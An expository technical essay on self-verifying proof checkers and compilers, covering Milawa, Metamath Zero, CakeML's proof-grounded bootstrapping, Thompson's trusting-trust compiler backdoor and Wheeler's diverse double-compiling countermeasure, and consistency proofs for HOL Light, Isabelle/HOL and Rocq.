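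Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, show what the levels save by building one moderately difficult proof at each of them. A selection:

| Level | What the level adds | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Propositional shortcuts | 8,289 | 8 h 44 min |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1 h 29 min |
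| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 31 min |
| 9 | Simple rewriting | 129 | 7 min |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 3 min |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 GB of memory.

Milawa also helped to find these proofs. Davis (2009) explains in *A self-verifying theorem prover* that the Level 11 prover, still unverified, first proved that every level is faithful to Level 1. Other functions then translated each proof into steps that the level below could check. If a bug in Level 11 had produced a bad proof, a lower level would have rejected it. Moore reports in *Milawa* that one of the proofs for the last switch was 1.9 GB, though Davis later found a way to shrink it.

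The whole chain has 13,563 theorems and fills 8.4 GB. *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) reports that checking it takes 16 hours on an ordinary Lisp system.

### Why consistency isn't enough for the switch

When the new checker accepts a proof of φ, its faithfulness implies that φ has a Level 1 proof. The kernel then records φ itself as a theorem. By Löb's theorem, the logic can't prove "if φ is provable, then φ" unless it already proves φ, so the kernel uses a separate rule, outside the logic, to go from "φ is provable" to φ. The rule is safe if a proof actually exists whenever the logic proves that one does.

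A consistent logic can prove that a new checker is faithful when it isn't. One example, from the first section, is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which proves that every sentence is provable in that same theory. Suppose a kernel like Milawa's worked in this theory and was given a new checker that accepts everything. The theory would prove that the checker is faithful, so the kernel would switch to it and then accept 0 = 1.

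Users of a checker that extends itself in this way must therefore trust both that its logic is consistent and that whenever the logic proves a proof exists, there really is one.

### Down to the machine code

The faithfulness proofs are about mathematical functions, but the kernel runs Lisp programs with the same definitions. A mistake in the Lisp system could make the programs behave differently from the functions. In 2007 Davis suggested running the check on several Lisp systems and kinds of hardware, since they were unlikely to share an error.

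Magnus Myreen and Davis later replaced the ordinary Lisp system with one of their own, Jitawa, which consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and a small unverified program that starts it. With HOL4, an established proof assistant for a stronger logic, they proved that:

- every theorem of Milawa's logic is true;
- the kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp including the Level 1 checker, is faithful to that logic;
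- Jitawa runs the kernel correctly.

Together, these imply that when Milawa runs on Jitawa, it never reports a false statement as proved, whatever switches it has made. This covers the danger described above because it establishes that the statements Milawa proves are true, not only consistent. Milawa couldn't have proved this about itself, but HOL4 could because its logic is strong enough to define truth for Milawa's logic.

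The theorem allows any run to stop with an error message, so a program that always did so immediately would also satisfy it. To show that Jitawa does more than that, Davis and Myreen ran all of Milawa's faithfulness proofs on it, which took five days.

The HOL4 proof uncovered two bugs in the kernel. One was an omission in the initial table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed lists of parameters. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either. Both bugs dated back to the original kernel, and Milawa had completed its self-verification with them in place. They also appeared in the text of Davis's dissertation, which many careful people had read.

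The work took about four person-years, and the result still depends on unproved assumptions. HOL4 or the software beneath it might have a bug. The description of the processor might be wrong, or a real processor might not match it. Jitawa also relies on the operating system to read its input and to keep other programs out of its memory. One of the definitions in the theorem might not mean what Davis and Myreen intended.

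### Metamath Zero

Verifying Milawa down to its machine code required a second proof assistant. With Metamath Zero, Mario Carneiro is trying to do without one. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) describes the goal as a small checker that can verify the machine-code file it runs from.

The checker takes two files. People need to read the specification file, which contains the axioms, the definitions and the statements of the theorems. They can ignore the proof file, which contains the instructions for deriving them. All the tools that help people write proofs are separate programs, and a bug in one of them can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

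Metamath Zero has no fixed axioms. Its logic provides variables, substitution, definitions and a way to apply earlier theorems, and the user writes the axioms of PA or of set theory in the specification. It descends from Metamath, an even simpler system that Norman Megill developed in 1990. Carneiro found Metamath slightly too simple.

Metamath stores formulas as strings of symbols. If an author defined implication without parentheses, the string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ could mean ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), which is true, or (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is false. Someone could prove the string in its true sense and then use it in its false sense. Since ⊥ → ⊥ is a theorem, modus ponens would then give ⊥. Metamath's main library has the parentheses, but the checker relies on the library's authors to avoid this ambiguity. Metamath Zero stores formulas as trees, so the two readings stay distinct.

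The time needed to check a proof is roughly proportional to its length. In *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro (2020) reports checking Metamath's main library, which has more than 23,000 proofs in set theory, in under 200 milliseconds. The fastest earlier checker took 700 milliseconds on an older machine. At that speed, anyone who doubts a result can repeat the check. Carneiro also imagines a computer that checks a proof of its operating system's correctness at every startup.

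Proving anything about a file of machine code requires a definition of what the processor does with it. Carneiro described the instruction set rather than the circuits, because manufacturers keep the circuits secret and change them often. The instruction set of Intel's x86 processors has stayed compatible since 1978.

The specification is written in Peano arithmetic. It represents the state of the machine by the position in the program, the contents of 16 registers and the memory, a few status bits, the remaining input, and the output so far. It also defines which states can follow which. Several states can follow if Intel's manual doesn't specify a result, and none can if the program does something forbidden, such as writing to protected memory.

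Arithmetic and basic data structures take 311 lines, the processor 1,095, and the file format and system calls 237. A sceptic has to read these, along with the definition of the logic and the statement of the theorem. The sceptic doesn't have to trust a compiler, because the theorem is about the machine code itself.

Carneiro doesn't reach the goal in any of these works. In 2019 the verified checker was still under construction, and the 2020 paper describes the correctness proof as ongoing. Carneiro's later dissertation, also titled *Metamath Zero*, adds a programming language and a compiler that produces a correctness proof along with the machine code. But the dissertation describes the general theorems about the compiler as work in progress and the verified checker as future work.

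### What the two systems give up

Willard and Pakhomov had to give up basic facts of arithmetic, such as that any two numbers have a product or that every number has a successor. Milawa and Metamath Zero don't have to give up such facts. Metamath Zero can check proofs in full set theory because the user supplies the axioms. Carneiro's specification of the processor requires only Peano arithmetic.

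Systems that verify themselves give up convenience in the part that people have to trust. Milawa's logic has no types, no functions that take other functions as inputs, and no quantifiers. A theorem holds for every value of its variables, and to express "there is an x" a user has to define a function that picks out such an x. Davis accepted these limits partly because a simple logic makes it easier to treat programs as objects that the logic can reason about.

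Milawa's logic is also weaker than HOL4's. That allowed HOL4 to prove its theorems true, but the faithfulness proofs don't depend on it.

Carneiro calls Metamath Zero "laughably weak" beside Lean, a popular proof assistant with a rich system of types, referring to the features of the language rather than the theorems it can check. A single Lean definition with many cases can specify what every processor instruction does, whereas in Metamath Zero Carneiro had to state the behaviour of each instruction as a separate theorem. Even so, the Metamath Zero specification of the processor was only about 40 per cent longer than a 766-line Lean version.

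Richer kernels make self-verification harder. The dissertation describes a verified checker for Lean, Isabelle or Coq (now Rocq) as nearly impossible, although researchers have since made progress on such kernels. Automation is easier to trust if it stays outside the kernel, but it must then write out every proof step. Milawa's levels avoid that work by verifying the automation once, so Level 11 never has to produce a full proof.

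### What is a passed self-check worth?

A checker with a bug that lets it accept false statements might also accept the false statement that it has no such bug. Carneiro raised this problem in 2019, and the dissertation compares a checker's proof of its own correctness to a suspect's claim to be truthful.

How much we learn from a self-check depends on how likely an unsound checker is to pass it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 checkers, or 1 per cent, are unsound, and that all 9,900 sound checkers pass but only 10 per cent of the unsound ones do. Then 9,910 checkers pass, and 10 of them are unsound. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a checker is unsound from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

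If unsound checkers always pass, all 10,000 pass and 100 of them are unsound. The chance that a passing checker is unsound is still 1 per cent, so we have learned nothing. Running the same check again doesn't help in either case, because a program that accepted a bad proof once will normally accept it again.

These figures are only illustrative, but we can identify some of what makes a faulty checker more or less likely to pass. If the logic is sound and the bug is in the program, the claim that the program is faithful is false and has no valid proof. The checker can therefore accept a supposed proof of it only by accepting an invalid step.

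An honest author who works through the code line by line will probably get stuck at the faulty line, and would get past it only by accidentally writing an invalid step that the bug lets through. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the author's success in writing the proof. A program that searches for anything the checker will accept is much more likely to exploit the bug, because a single contradiction is enough to prove everything. If such a program found the proof, the 10 per cent in the example could be close to 100.

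An inconsistent logic is harder to detect this way, because a checker that correctly implements it would pass. If 20 of the 100 unsound checkers have an inconsistent logic and the other 80 have a bug, all 20 pass, along with 8 of the 80. Then 28 of the 9,928 checkers that pass are unsound, or nearly 0.3 per cent. Even a perfect test for bugs would only reduce this to 0.2 per cent.

Milawa's self-verification has a similar limitation, because the faithfulness proofs compare each level with Level 1, which is the definition of a proof. If Level 1 also accepted invalid proofs, it would still accept every valid proof that Davis gave it, and the later levels would still be faithful to it. Completing the chain therefore gives strong evidence about Level 11 if Level 1 is right, but almost none about Level 1 itself. Davis claims no more than this. The evidence about Level 1 comes from people reading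 its 800 lines and from the HOL4 proof.

Metamath Zero's self-check would reveal more about the basic checker, because it would compare the machine code with a separate definition of the logic. If the machine code had a bug, it would not match the definition, and an honest author would have trouble proving that it did.

Carneiro argues that a self-check is most useful when combined with a person reading the code, because people and programs fail in different ways. A reader gets tired and skips a line, while a program checks every line but may itself have the bug in question. If a reader also missed 10 per cent of unsound checkers, independently of the self-check, only 1 of the 100 would pass both, and the chance that a checker is unsound would fall to about 0.01 per cent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the proof's author may also have overlooked a bug subtle enough for the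 reader to miss.

People can check a proof checker by reading its code only if the code is short enough. According to *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Moore said that for years the code of the prover NQTHM, an ancestor of Milawa, was longer than all the proofs it had checked. During that time, reading the proofs themselves would have been a better way to be sure of them than reading the prover's code.

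A second checker can replace the reader, but the same caution about independence applies. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes how both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker accepted a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers.

Some people distrust all such evidence. In a mailing-list discussion, Paulson described a sceptic who sees even a fully verified prover on a verified compiler as just thousands more lines of code. His answer was to write proofs that a mathematician can follow without trusting the machine. That can work for a theorem with a readable proof, but the proofs behind Milawa take up 8.4 GB, which is too much for anyone to read.

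## How does a verified compiler compile itself?

Proving a compiler's source code correct doesn't guarantee that the compiler is correct, because an earlier compiler produced the machine code that actually runs. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that this machine code can misbehave even when the source code is flawless.

### A back door with no trace in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a harmless example. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, character code 11. The C compiler is itself written in C. To add `\v` to the language, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The source then defines `\v` only as `\v`. The number 11 remains in the compiler's machine code, and each compiler inserts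 it into the next one it compiles.

Thompson used the same effect to hide a back door:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that the compiler recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed.
2. A further change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the result.
3. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the resulting machine code and deleted both changes from the source.

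Whenever anyone compiled the clean source with the installed compiler, the result contained the back door again. A proof that the source was correct would have been valid but would not have revealed the back door. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson actually got such a compiler installed but never released it. A bug made it grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed, and experimented until they broke the part that copied the back door, perhaps without ever realising what it was. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that tools that run after compilation also need to be trustworthy.

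### Bootstrapping inside a theorem prover

CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, is written as a function in the proof assistant Coq and proved correct there. Running it requires translating the function into the language OCaml and compiling that with the ordinary OCaml compiler, and neither step has a proof.

Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014), in *CakeML*, closed the gap with what they believe was the first bootstrapping of a formally verified compiler. CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, and also the name of its compiler. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, calls the method *proof-grounded bootstrapping*. It has five steps, all of which take place in HOL4, the proof assistant that also verified Milawa:

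1. **Write the compiler as a mathematical function.** This function, *compile*, takes a program and returns a list of bytes.
2. **Prove it correct.** For every program P, the machine code *compile*(P) behaves as P prescribes.
3. **Turn the function into a program.** A compiler needs program text as its input, and a function in logic isn't program text. A tool reads the equations that define *compile*, writes a CakeML program C, and proves that running C computes *compile*.
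4. **Run the compiler on itself.** HOL4 works out *compile*(C) by applying the definition of *compile* one small inference at a time. The result is a theorem, *compile*(C) = B, where B is a particular list of bytes.
5. **Combine the theorems.** By step 2, B behaves as C prescribes. By step 3, C computes *compile*. So running B computes *compile*.

The tool in step 3 works on any function whose equations look enough like ML. For example, from fac 0 = 1 and fac (n + 1) = (n + 1) × fac n, it writes a factorial program and proves that the program computes fac. (In step 4, HOL4 skips the parser and the type checker, because the tool has already produced C in the form that the later stages need. C itself includes both.)

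No earlier version of the CakeML compiler produced B, so none could have passed a back door on to it. The argument also doesn't rely on self-reference, because the theorem in step 2 covers every program, including C. With a different program in place of C, the same steps yield verified machine code for that program.

HOL4, not the compiler, does all the proving. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't rule out proving the compiler correct, just as it doesn't rule out proving a proof checker faithful.

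### Proving that the compiler preserves behaviour

In 2014 the compiler translated itself only as far as a simple intermediate code. The last stage, from there to machine code, was verified separately, outside the bootstrapping. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a second version that compiles itself all the way to machine-code bytes.

That version translates a program through 12 intermediate languages, each of which drops some feature that machine code lacks or adds a detail that it needs. Each translation has a proof that the program behaves the same before and after, except that it may run out of memory, and these proofs are chained together. "Behaviour" here means what the program exchanges with the outside world and whether it ever stops.

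The proofs follow a program's run from beginning to end, so programs that never stop need separate treatment. Kumar and colleagues added a clock that ticks down at every function call and halts the program at zero. The clock exists only in the proof and adds nothing to the machine code. They proved that if the source program runs out of time with a given clock setting, so does the compiled program. A program that runs forever runs out of time at every setting, and therefore its compiled version does too. The compiled version must also run forever, because if it ever stopped, a high enough setting would let it finish in time.

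### What the theorem promises

According to the theorem that Tan and colleagues prove, any machine code that the compiler produces does one of two things. It behaves exactly as the source program prescribes, or it does so up to some point and then stops with an out-of-memory error. The theorem assumes that:

- the compiler's settings are valid and match the machine;
- the machine starts in the right state, with the code loaded and the memory set aside;
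- nothing else on the machine changes the program's memory;
- outside functions that the program calls, for instance to read a file, behave as the source-level model describes.

The out-of-memory clause is there because CakeML's definition puts no limit on memory, while real machines have limited memory. Taken literally, the clause would also allow a useless compiler whose programs all stop immediately with an out-of-memory error, much as Milawa's theorem allows a prover that always gives up. Tan and colleagues note that simple experiments rule this out. Three of their 16 test programs ran out of memory with 10 MB, and none did with the default of 1,000 MB.

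The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. If it reports a syntax or type error, the program is invalid, because the parser and type checker have been proved to accept every valid program. In rare cases, it fails because a jump in the machine code is too long to encode, but this never happened with the test programs.

For the bootstrapped compiler, the theorem implies that B prints exactly what *compile* would return, unless it runs out of memory. It prints the new program's machine code inside a short piece of unverified assembly code, which an ordinary linker turns into a runnable file. Tan and colleagues didn't prove this whole process correct in one theorem, because they had no formal model of linking and saw little to gain from such a theorem without one.

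The theorem also covers only one round of self-compilation. In *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, Yong Kiam Tan (2017) asked the other developers about proving a version for several rounds, with the first inside HOL4 and the rest outside. The first round could then use a fast, simple version of the compiler, and its output would compile the compiler again with every optimisation switched on.

### A day and a half to compile one program

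By the time of Kumar's dissertation, the project had grown to roughly 100,000 lines of definitions, proofs and proof automation, not counting HOL4's own libraries. The tool in step 3 turned the parser, type checker and compiler into 428 CakeML declarations.

For the second version, step 3 took about 9 hours and step 4 another 24 to 30, because HOL4 has to justify every step of the computation. Tan and colleagues got the time down to this partly by compiling independent pieces in parallel and storing the encodings of common instructions for reuse.

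They also moved the task of assigning registers out of the logic. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots its instructions work on, so a compiler must decide which values share them. Compiling the compiler involves 5,110 such problems, and solving them by inference was infeasible. Instead, an ordinary program finds the solutions, and HOL4 checks that no two conflicting values share a register. A wrong solution would fail the check, so nobody has to trust the program.

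The compiled programs were slow at first. In 2014, Kumar and colleagues ran four small tests and measured speed relative to OCaml's interpreter, which runs programs without compiling them to machine code. A value of 2 means twice as fast as the interpreter. Poly/ML is an ordinary compiler for Standard ML.

| Test program | CakeML | Compiled OCaml | Poly/ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
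| Sorting a list | 0.6 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| Queue operations | 0.4 | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Building a binary tree | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The first version of CakeML was slower than the interpreter on three of the four tests. The second version did much better. On small programs that don't modify data in place, Tan and colleagues found it relatively close in speed to established ML compilers. When all the compilers used integers of unlimited size, it was the fastest on two Fibonacci tests. It did worse on programs that rely on arrays, and the ML compiler MLton was much faster at arithmetic with very large numbers.

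As of 2026, the CakeML website offers recent bootstrapped compilers for download. The latest version has eight intermediate languages instead of 12 and produces code for six types of processor, one more than in 2019. Other verified compilers now build on it, including PureCake, for a Haskell-like language, and Pancake, for systems programming. CakeML's standard library is still under development.

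### Checking a compiler without a proof

Developers often check that an ordinary compiler, given its own source, reproduces its own machine code exactly. This catches many accidental errors, but it doesn't prove that the compiler is correct. If the source contains a mistake in how it translates division, but the compiler itself never divides, it will reproduce itself exactly and still miscompile programs that do. Thompson's compiler would also pass, once the extra byte was fixed, because it reinserts its back door every time it compiles itself.

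David A. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a better test from an idea of the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose that A is the machine code of a compiler that is supposed to have compiled itself from the source s. The test uses a second, unrelated compiler T:

1. Compile s with T. Call the result A₁.
2. Compile s with A₁. Call the result A₂.
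3. Compare A₂ with A, bit by bit.

A₁ will look nothing like A, because different compilers produce different machine code. But if A was faithfully compiled from s, both are versions of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Given s, A₁ produces A₂, and A produces another copy of A, so A₂ and A should be identical. If A contains a back door like Thompson's and T doesn't, A₁ is clean, so A₂ is clean too and differs from A.

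Wheeler proved formally that if A₂ and A match, A corresponds exactly to s. The proof assumes that T correctly handles the language of s and contains nothing malicious that affects this test. A second proof shows that an honest compiler passes the test under normal conditions if the compiler described by s always gives the same output for the same input. A mismatch means that an assumption is false, but the cause may not be an attack. Wheeler found that organisations often fail to record everything needed to rebuild a compiler exactly.

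T may be slow, and it may even be malicious in ways that don't affect the test. Using T for everything would only move the problem to T, which everyone would then have to trust completely. When T is used as a check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building an entire operating system from source, have since applied it. They rebuilt their compiler on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with a different compiler, and got bit-for-bit identical results every time. Wheeler welcomes this but considers the evidence limited, because the three distributions share many components and three of the checks used versions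 of the same compiler.

A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. Someone still has to read the source, which may contain mistakes or even a visible back door. CakeML's theorem also shows that the compiler described by the source is correct, but proving it took years, while Wheeler's test needs only a second compiler and a build that others can repeat.

The two methods can also work together. Wheeler suggests that a simple verified compiler would make an ideal T. CakeML couldn't serve as T for GCC, however, because T must compile the source of the compiler under test, and CakeML doesn't compile C or C++.

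### What CakeML gives up

CakeML's builders work in higher-order logic, which is far stronger than PA. Like the builders of Milawa and Metamath Zero, they kept arithmetic but sacrificed convenience, some speed and a great deal of time.

In 2014 the language had no input or output functions, no records (data with named fields) and no functors, which build modules from other modules. By 2019 it had input and output but still no records. It also had no separate type for small integers, so every calculation had to allow for numbers of any size.

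The need for a proof also shaped the compiler's design. Tan and colleagues think that verifying a compiler that wasn't designed for verification would take too much work to be practical. For instance, they permanently reserved some registers because this simplified the proof, although a standard method would have made better use of them. The work has continued for more than a decade, and the website lists over 50 contributors besides the main developers.

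### What remains trusted

Anyone who relies on the CakeML compiler still has to trust HOL4, whose kernel has about 1,000 lines, and the logic behind it. They also have to trust the model of the processor. Kumar and colleagues see no good way to avoid this, since the only alternative is to run everything on a verified processor. But the model only has to be right about the instructions the compiler uses. The operating system, the linker and the program's startup code are also unverified.

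The definition of CakeML matters to programmers who write CakeML by hand, because the theorem guarantees only that their programs do what the definition prescribes. It matters less for programs that the tool in step 3 writes. For those, the definition appears in both the proof about the program and the proof about the compiler, but not in the theorem HOL4 gets by combining them. If the definition made + mean subtraction, the tool could not prove that a program using + adds numbers, and it would have to write the program differently. The same applies to step 5, where HOL4 concludes that B computes *compile*. But the claim that *compile* is a correct compiler for CakeML still depends on the definition.

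Thompson's attack remains possible only through the ordinary Standard ML compiler that built the copy of HOL4 used to check CakeML's proofs. A back door in that compiler could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem. Kumar and colleagues write that, apart from this exception, their result doesn't depend on other compilers, and they suggest that doubters recheck the proofs with a separate tool. Another option is to run the theorem prover itself as verified machine code. Candle, a verified version of the prover HOL Light, does this using CakeML.

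## What can a proof assistant with a strong logic prove about its own logic?

Running a prover as verified machine code removes doubts about its compiler, but not about its logic. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL all use higher-order logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, none of them can prove this logic consistent unless it is inconsistent.

A proof assistant can get close to proving its own logic consistent in two ways. It can prove the consistency of a slightly weaker version of the logic, or it can add an assumption and prove the consistency of the original. John Harrison did both for HOL Light in 2006, following a suggestion by Rob Arthan.

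### One axiom makes the difference

In higher-order logic every expression has a type. HOL Light starts with two types, the truth values and the "individuals". For any two types A and B, there is also a type of functions from A to B. A set of individuals is a function from individuals to truth values that gives "true" for the set's members.

The axiom of infinity states that some function from individuals to individuals never gives the same value twice, yet misses some individual. The successor function on the natural numbers is an example, and the number it misses is 0. HOL Light has no other axiom about the individuals.

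Without the axiom of infinity, there might be only one individual. There would then be two functions from individuals to truth values, four from truth values to truth values, and 2^4 = 16 from those four functions to truth values. Every type would be finite. The rules of proof preserve truth in this model, and a contradiction isn't true in it, so the logic without the axiom is consistent. This argument requires a single infinite set with room for all the finite types. Ordinary higher-order logic has one, so HOL Light can prove that its logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

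HOL Light's axiom of infinity ensures that there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. There are more sets of numbers than numbers, more sets of those sets, and so on. Higher-order logic has a type for each of these levels, but it can't prove that any one type is large enough to hold them all. Harrison therefore added an axiom that such a type, I, exists. The type I is larger than the set of natural numbers, and any set smaller than I has fewer subsets than I has members. With this added axiom, HOL Light proves that its original logic is consistent. Standard set theory proves that sets like I exist, so the added axiom isn't controversial.

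The two proofs are almost identical. In the first, I is the same size as the set of natural numbers. Any smaller set is finite and has finitely many subsets, so the property assumed in the second proof is a theorem here. The second proof has one extra step, checking that the axiom of infinity is true in the model.

### What such a proof can catch

Neither proof helps someone who doubts the axiom of infinity, since the first leaves it out and the second assumes something stronger. But *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* points out that almost all the bugs in HOL Light and its relatives have involved renaming variables. Those bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom.

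HOL Light treats two variables with the same name but different types as different variables. Suppose that f takes a truth value x, ignores it, and returns another variable that is also named x but has an unspecified type α. Then f(true) = f(false) is a theorem, because f ignores its input. Users may replace α with any type, including the type of truth values. If the kernel makes that replacement without first renaming one of the variables, the two become the same variable, f returns its input, and the theorem turns into true = false. Harrison was most worried about the code that handles this, and proved that its method is correct.

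The proof covers a detailed model of the kernel, not the running program. Harrison translated much of the kernel's 400 or so lines of OCaml into mathematical functions by hand and left out the rules for defining new constants and types. The model also ignores some features of OCaml. In particular, OCaml programs could modify a string after creating it, so the kernel's protection of its own data was imperfect.

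A bug in HOL Light could also have made it accept an invalid consistency proof. Harrison thinks such a bug would be unlikely to affect only that proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, whose code has a very different structure.

### Definitions and a working kernel

Users of higher-order logic mostly build on definitions, and an overly permissive rule for definitions can make the logic inconsistent. Early versions of the HOL prover allowed a definition to contain a type variable α that didn't appear in the new constant's type. A user could then define a constant c as "α has exactly one member". This makes c true when α is a type with one member and false when α is the type of truth values, which has two.

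In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to cover definitions. They showed that any model of a theory can be extended to a model of the theory plus a new definition. The extended model interprets a new type as the set of existing objects that the definition picks out. The rule for defining types requires a proof that this set isn't empty.

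They also replaced Harrison's extra axiom with the hypothesis that some membership relation satisfies Zermelo's axioms of set theory. They worked in HOL4, whose logic stays unchanged, and their theorems state this assumption explicitly. For the logic without infinity, HOL4 can prove the hypothesis, because the finite sets built up from the empty set satisfy the required axioms. For the full logic, the hypothesis includes an infinite set, and HOL4 can't prove that a suitable relation exists, so the theorem could be only vacuously true.

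Kumar and colleagues then rewrote the kernel as functions in HOL4, staying close to the OCaml original. They proved that these functions produce only theorems the rules allow, and used the CakeML project's tool to turn them into a program. They wanted a prover in verified machine code that never prints a false theorem. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell published Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that builds on this work. Its soundness theorem has the same kind of hypothesis about set theory.

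Kumar suggests self-verification as a benchmark for theorem provers, just as self-compilation is a benchmark for compilers, and argues that a prover like this could verify its own machine code. The verification would still need the hypothesis about set theory.

### Where the first method stops

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) looked for the exact point at which proving facts about higher-order logic requires more than higher-order logic itself. They used Isabelle/HOL to study Church's type theory, the common core of these provers' logics. This core has no type variables, no choice operator and no axiom of infinity unless one adds it.

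The first consistency proof uses the model with one individual and needs no set theory. All the types in this model are finite, so the theory being proved consistent can't interpret arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

They then added a sentence for every number n stating that there are at least n individuals. For n = 3, the sentence is "there are x, y and z such that x ≠ y, x ≠ z and y ≠ z". Isabelle/HOL proves that the theory remains consistent when all of these sentences are added. As in Pakhomov's consistency proof for H_{<ω}, a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and those are all true in a large enough finite model.

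This method fails for the axiom of infinity because no finite model satisfies it. If a function from a finite set to itself never repeats a value, it reaches every member of the set.

The axiom is also stronger than all the "at least n" sentences combined. If f never repeats a value and misses the individual c, then c, f(c), f(f(c)) and so on are all different. For instance, f(f(c)) can't be c, because f misses c, and it can't be f(c), because f(c) and c are different and f never repeats a value. So the axiom proves every one of the sentences. But they don't prove the axiom, because a proof would use only finitely many of them, and those are all true in some finite model, where the axiom is false.

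The sentences together require infinitely many individuals, and every infinite set has a function of the kind that the axiom describes, but the function type of a Henkin model need not contain every function. Benzmüller and Kirchner construct a Henkin model that has infinitely many individuals but lacks any function that would make the axiom true. They use their completeness theorem, which implies that any sentence the theory doesn't prove is false in some Henkin model. A standard model contains every function, so the axiom is true in it whenever there are infinitely many individuals. Harrison and Kumar's group considered only standard models, where this difference doesn't arise.

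### What the set-theoretic universe adds

To prove the axiom of infinity consistent using a standard model, Isabelle/HOL would need a single type that holds all the levels of sets, and it can't prove that such a type exists. A Henkin model can be much smaller, but the completeness theorem yields one only if we already know that the axiom is consistent.

Gödel's theorem rules out every other method if Church's theory includes both infinity and the axiom of choice. The theory can then interpret the core of Isabelle/HOL's own logic, so proving the theory consistent in Isabelle/HOL would amount to a self-consistency proof. Benzmüller and Kirchner haven't formalised this argument, and they don't claim it for infinity without choice.

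To prove the consistency of the theory with both axioms, Benzmüller and Kirchner added a type of sets, developed by Paulson, that satisfies the axioms of standard set theory. In their model, the individuals are the natural numbers, and the function types contain all functions. The proof uses only seven assumptions about these sets. The most important resembles Harrison's axiom and states, roughly, that the subsets of a small collection form a small collection. Any type in the model can be reached from the natural numbers by forming the set of all subsets finitely many times. But the only example they give that satisfies the seven assumptions is the full universe of set theory, so they haven't proved consistency from a weaker theory.

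They need the universe only to show that the axiom is consistent. Once that is known, plain Isabelle/HOL can build a countable Henkin model of it. (They used Anthropic's Claude to draft proof scripts, and Isabelle's kernel checked all the proofs.)

Some users don't need the second result. LogiKEy, a framework for representing ethical and legal theories, doesn't assume an axiom of infinity, so the first result covers the logic it uses. Ordinary mathematics needs infinitely many objects, so mathematicians need the second result. That consistency proof assumes more than it establishes, so it is mainly useful for confirming that the rules are stated correctly.

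### Checking a proof can require computation

Rocq and Lean use dependent type theory, in which types can contain expressions. For example, "list of length 4" and "list of length 2 + 2" are the same type, but a checker has to calculate 2 + 2 to confirm this. Propositions are also types in these systems, and the members of a proposition are its proofs. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has a certain type, which may require long computations inside the types.

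If a computation never ended, the checker might never give an answer. Normalization is the property that every computation on a well-typed expression ends in an expression with nothing left to compute.

Normalization usually implies consistency. In dependent type theory, a contradiction is a type with no members, and a proof of it would be an expression e of that type with no unbound variables. By normalization, computing e would end in a final expression of the same type. That expression would have to start with one of the type's constructors, just as every natural number is either 0 or a successor. The empty type has no constructors, so e can't exist.

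A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own normalization. In *Relative normalization*, Dowek and Miquel (2023) show how to prove a weaker result of the form "if U is 1-consistent, then T has normalization". A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that a number with some checkable property exists, such a number really does exist. Users of Milawa have to trust it in a similar way when it switches to a new checker.

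The same limit applies to universes, which are types whose members are types. Rocq has an infinite hierarchy of them. Sozeau (2021) explains in *Touring the MetaCoq Project* that a version of the theory with a given number of universes can be proved consistent only in a version with at least one more.

### Assuming normalization or proving it

Rocq's kernel has about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 lines of C, compared with 400 lines for HOL Light's. Sozeau wrote in 2021 that at least once a year someone reports a bug that lets Rocq prove a contradiction.

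MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to build a verified checker for Rocq in Rocq. Its developers formalised the rules of Rocq's type theory, wrote a checker, and proved that it accepts exactly what those rules allow. They assume normalization as an axiom. Without it they couldn't even define the checker, because Rocq accepts only functions that provably terminate.

This axiom also includes the assumption that certain unverified components work correctly. MetaRocq relies on them to test whether recursive definitions terminate, which Rocq requires. MetaRocq lacks some of Rocq's features, such as modules and the rule that f is the same function as "the function that takes x to f(x)". In 2021 these gaps prevented it from checking most of Rocq's standard library.

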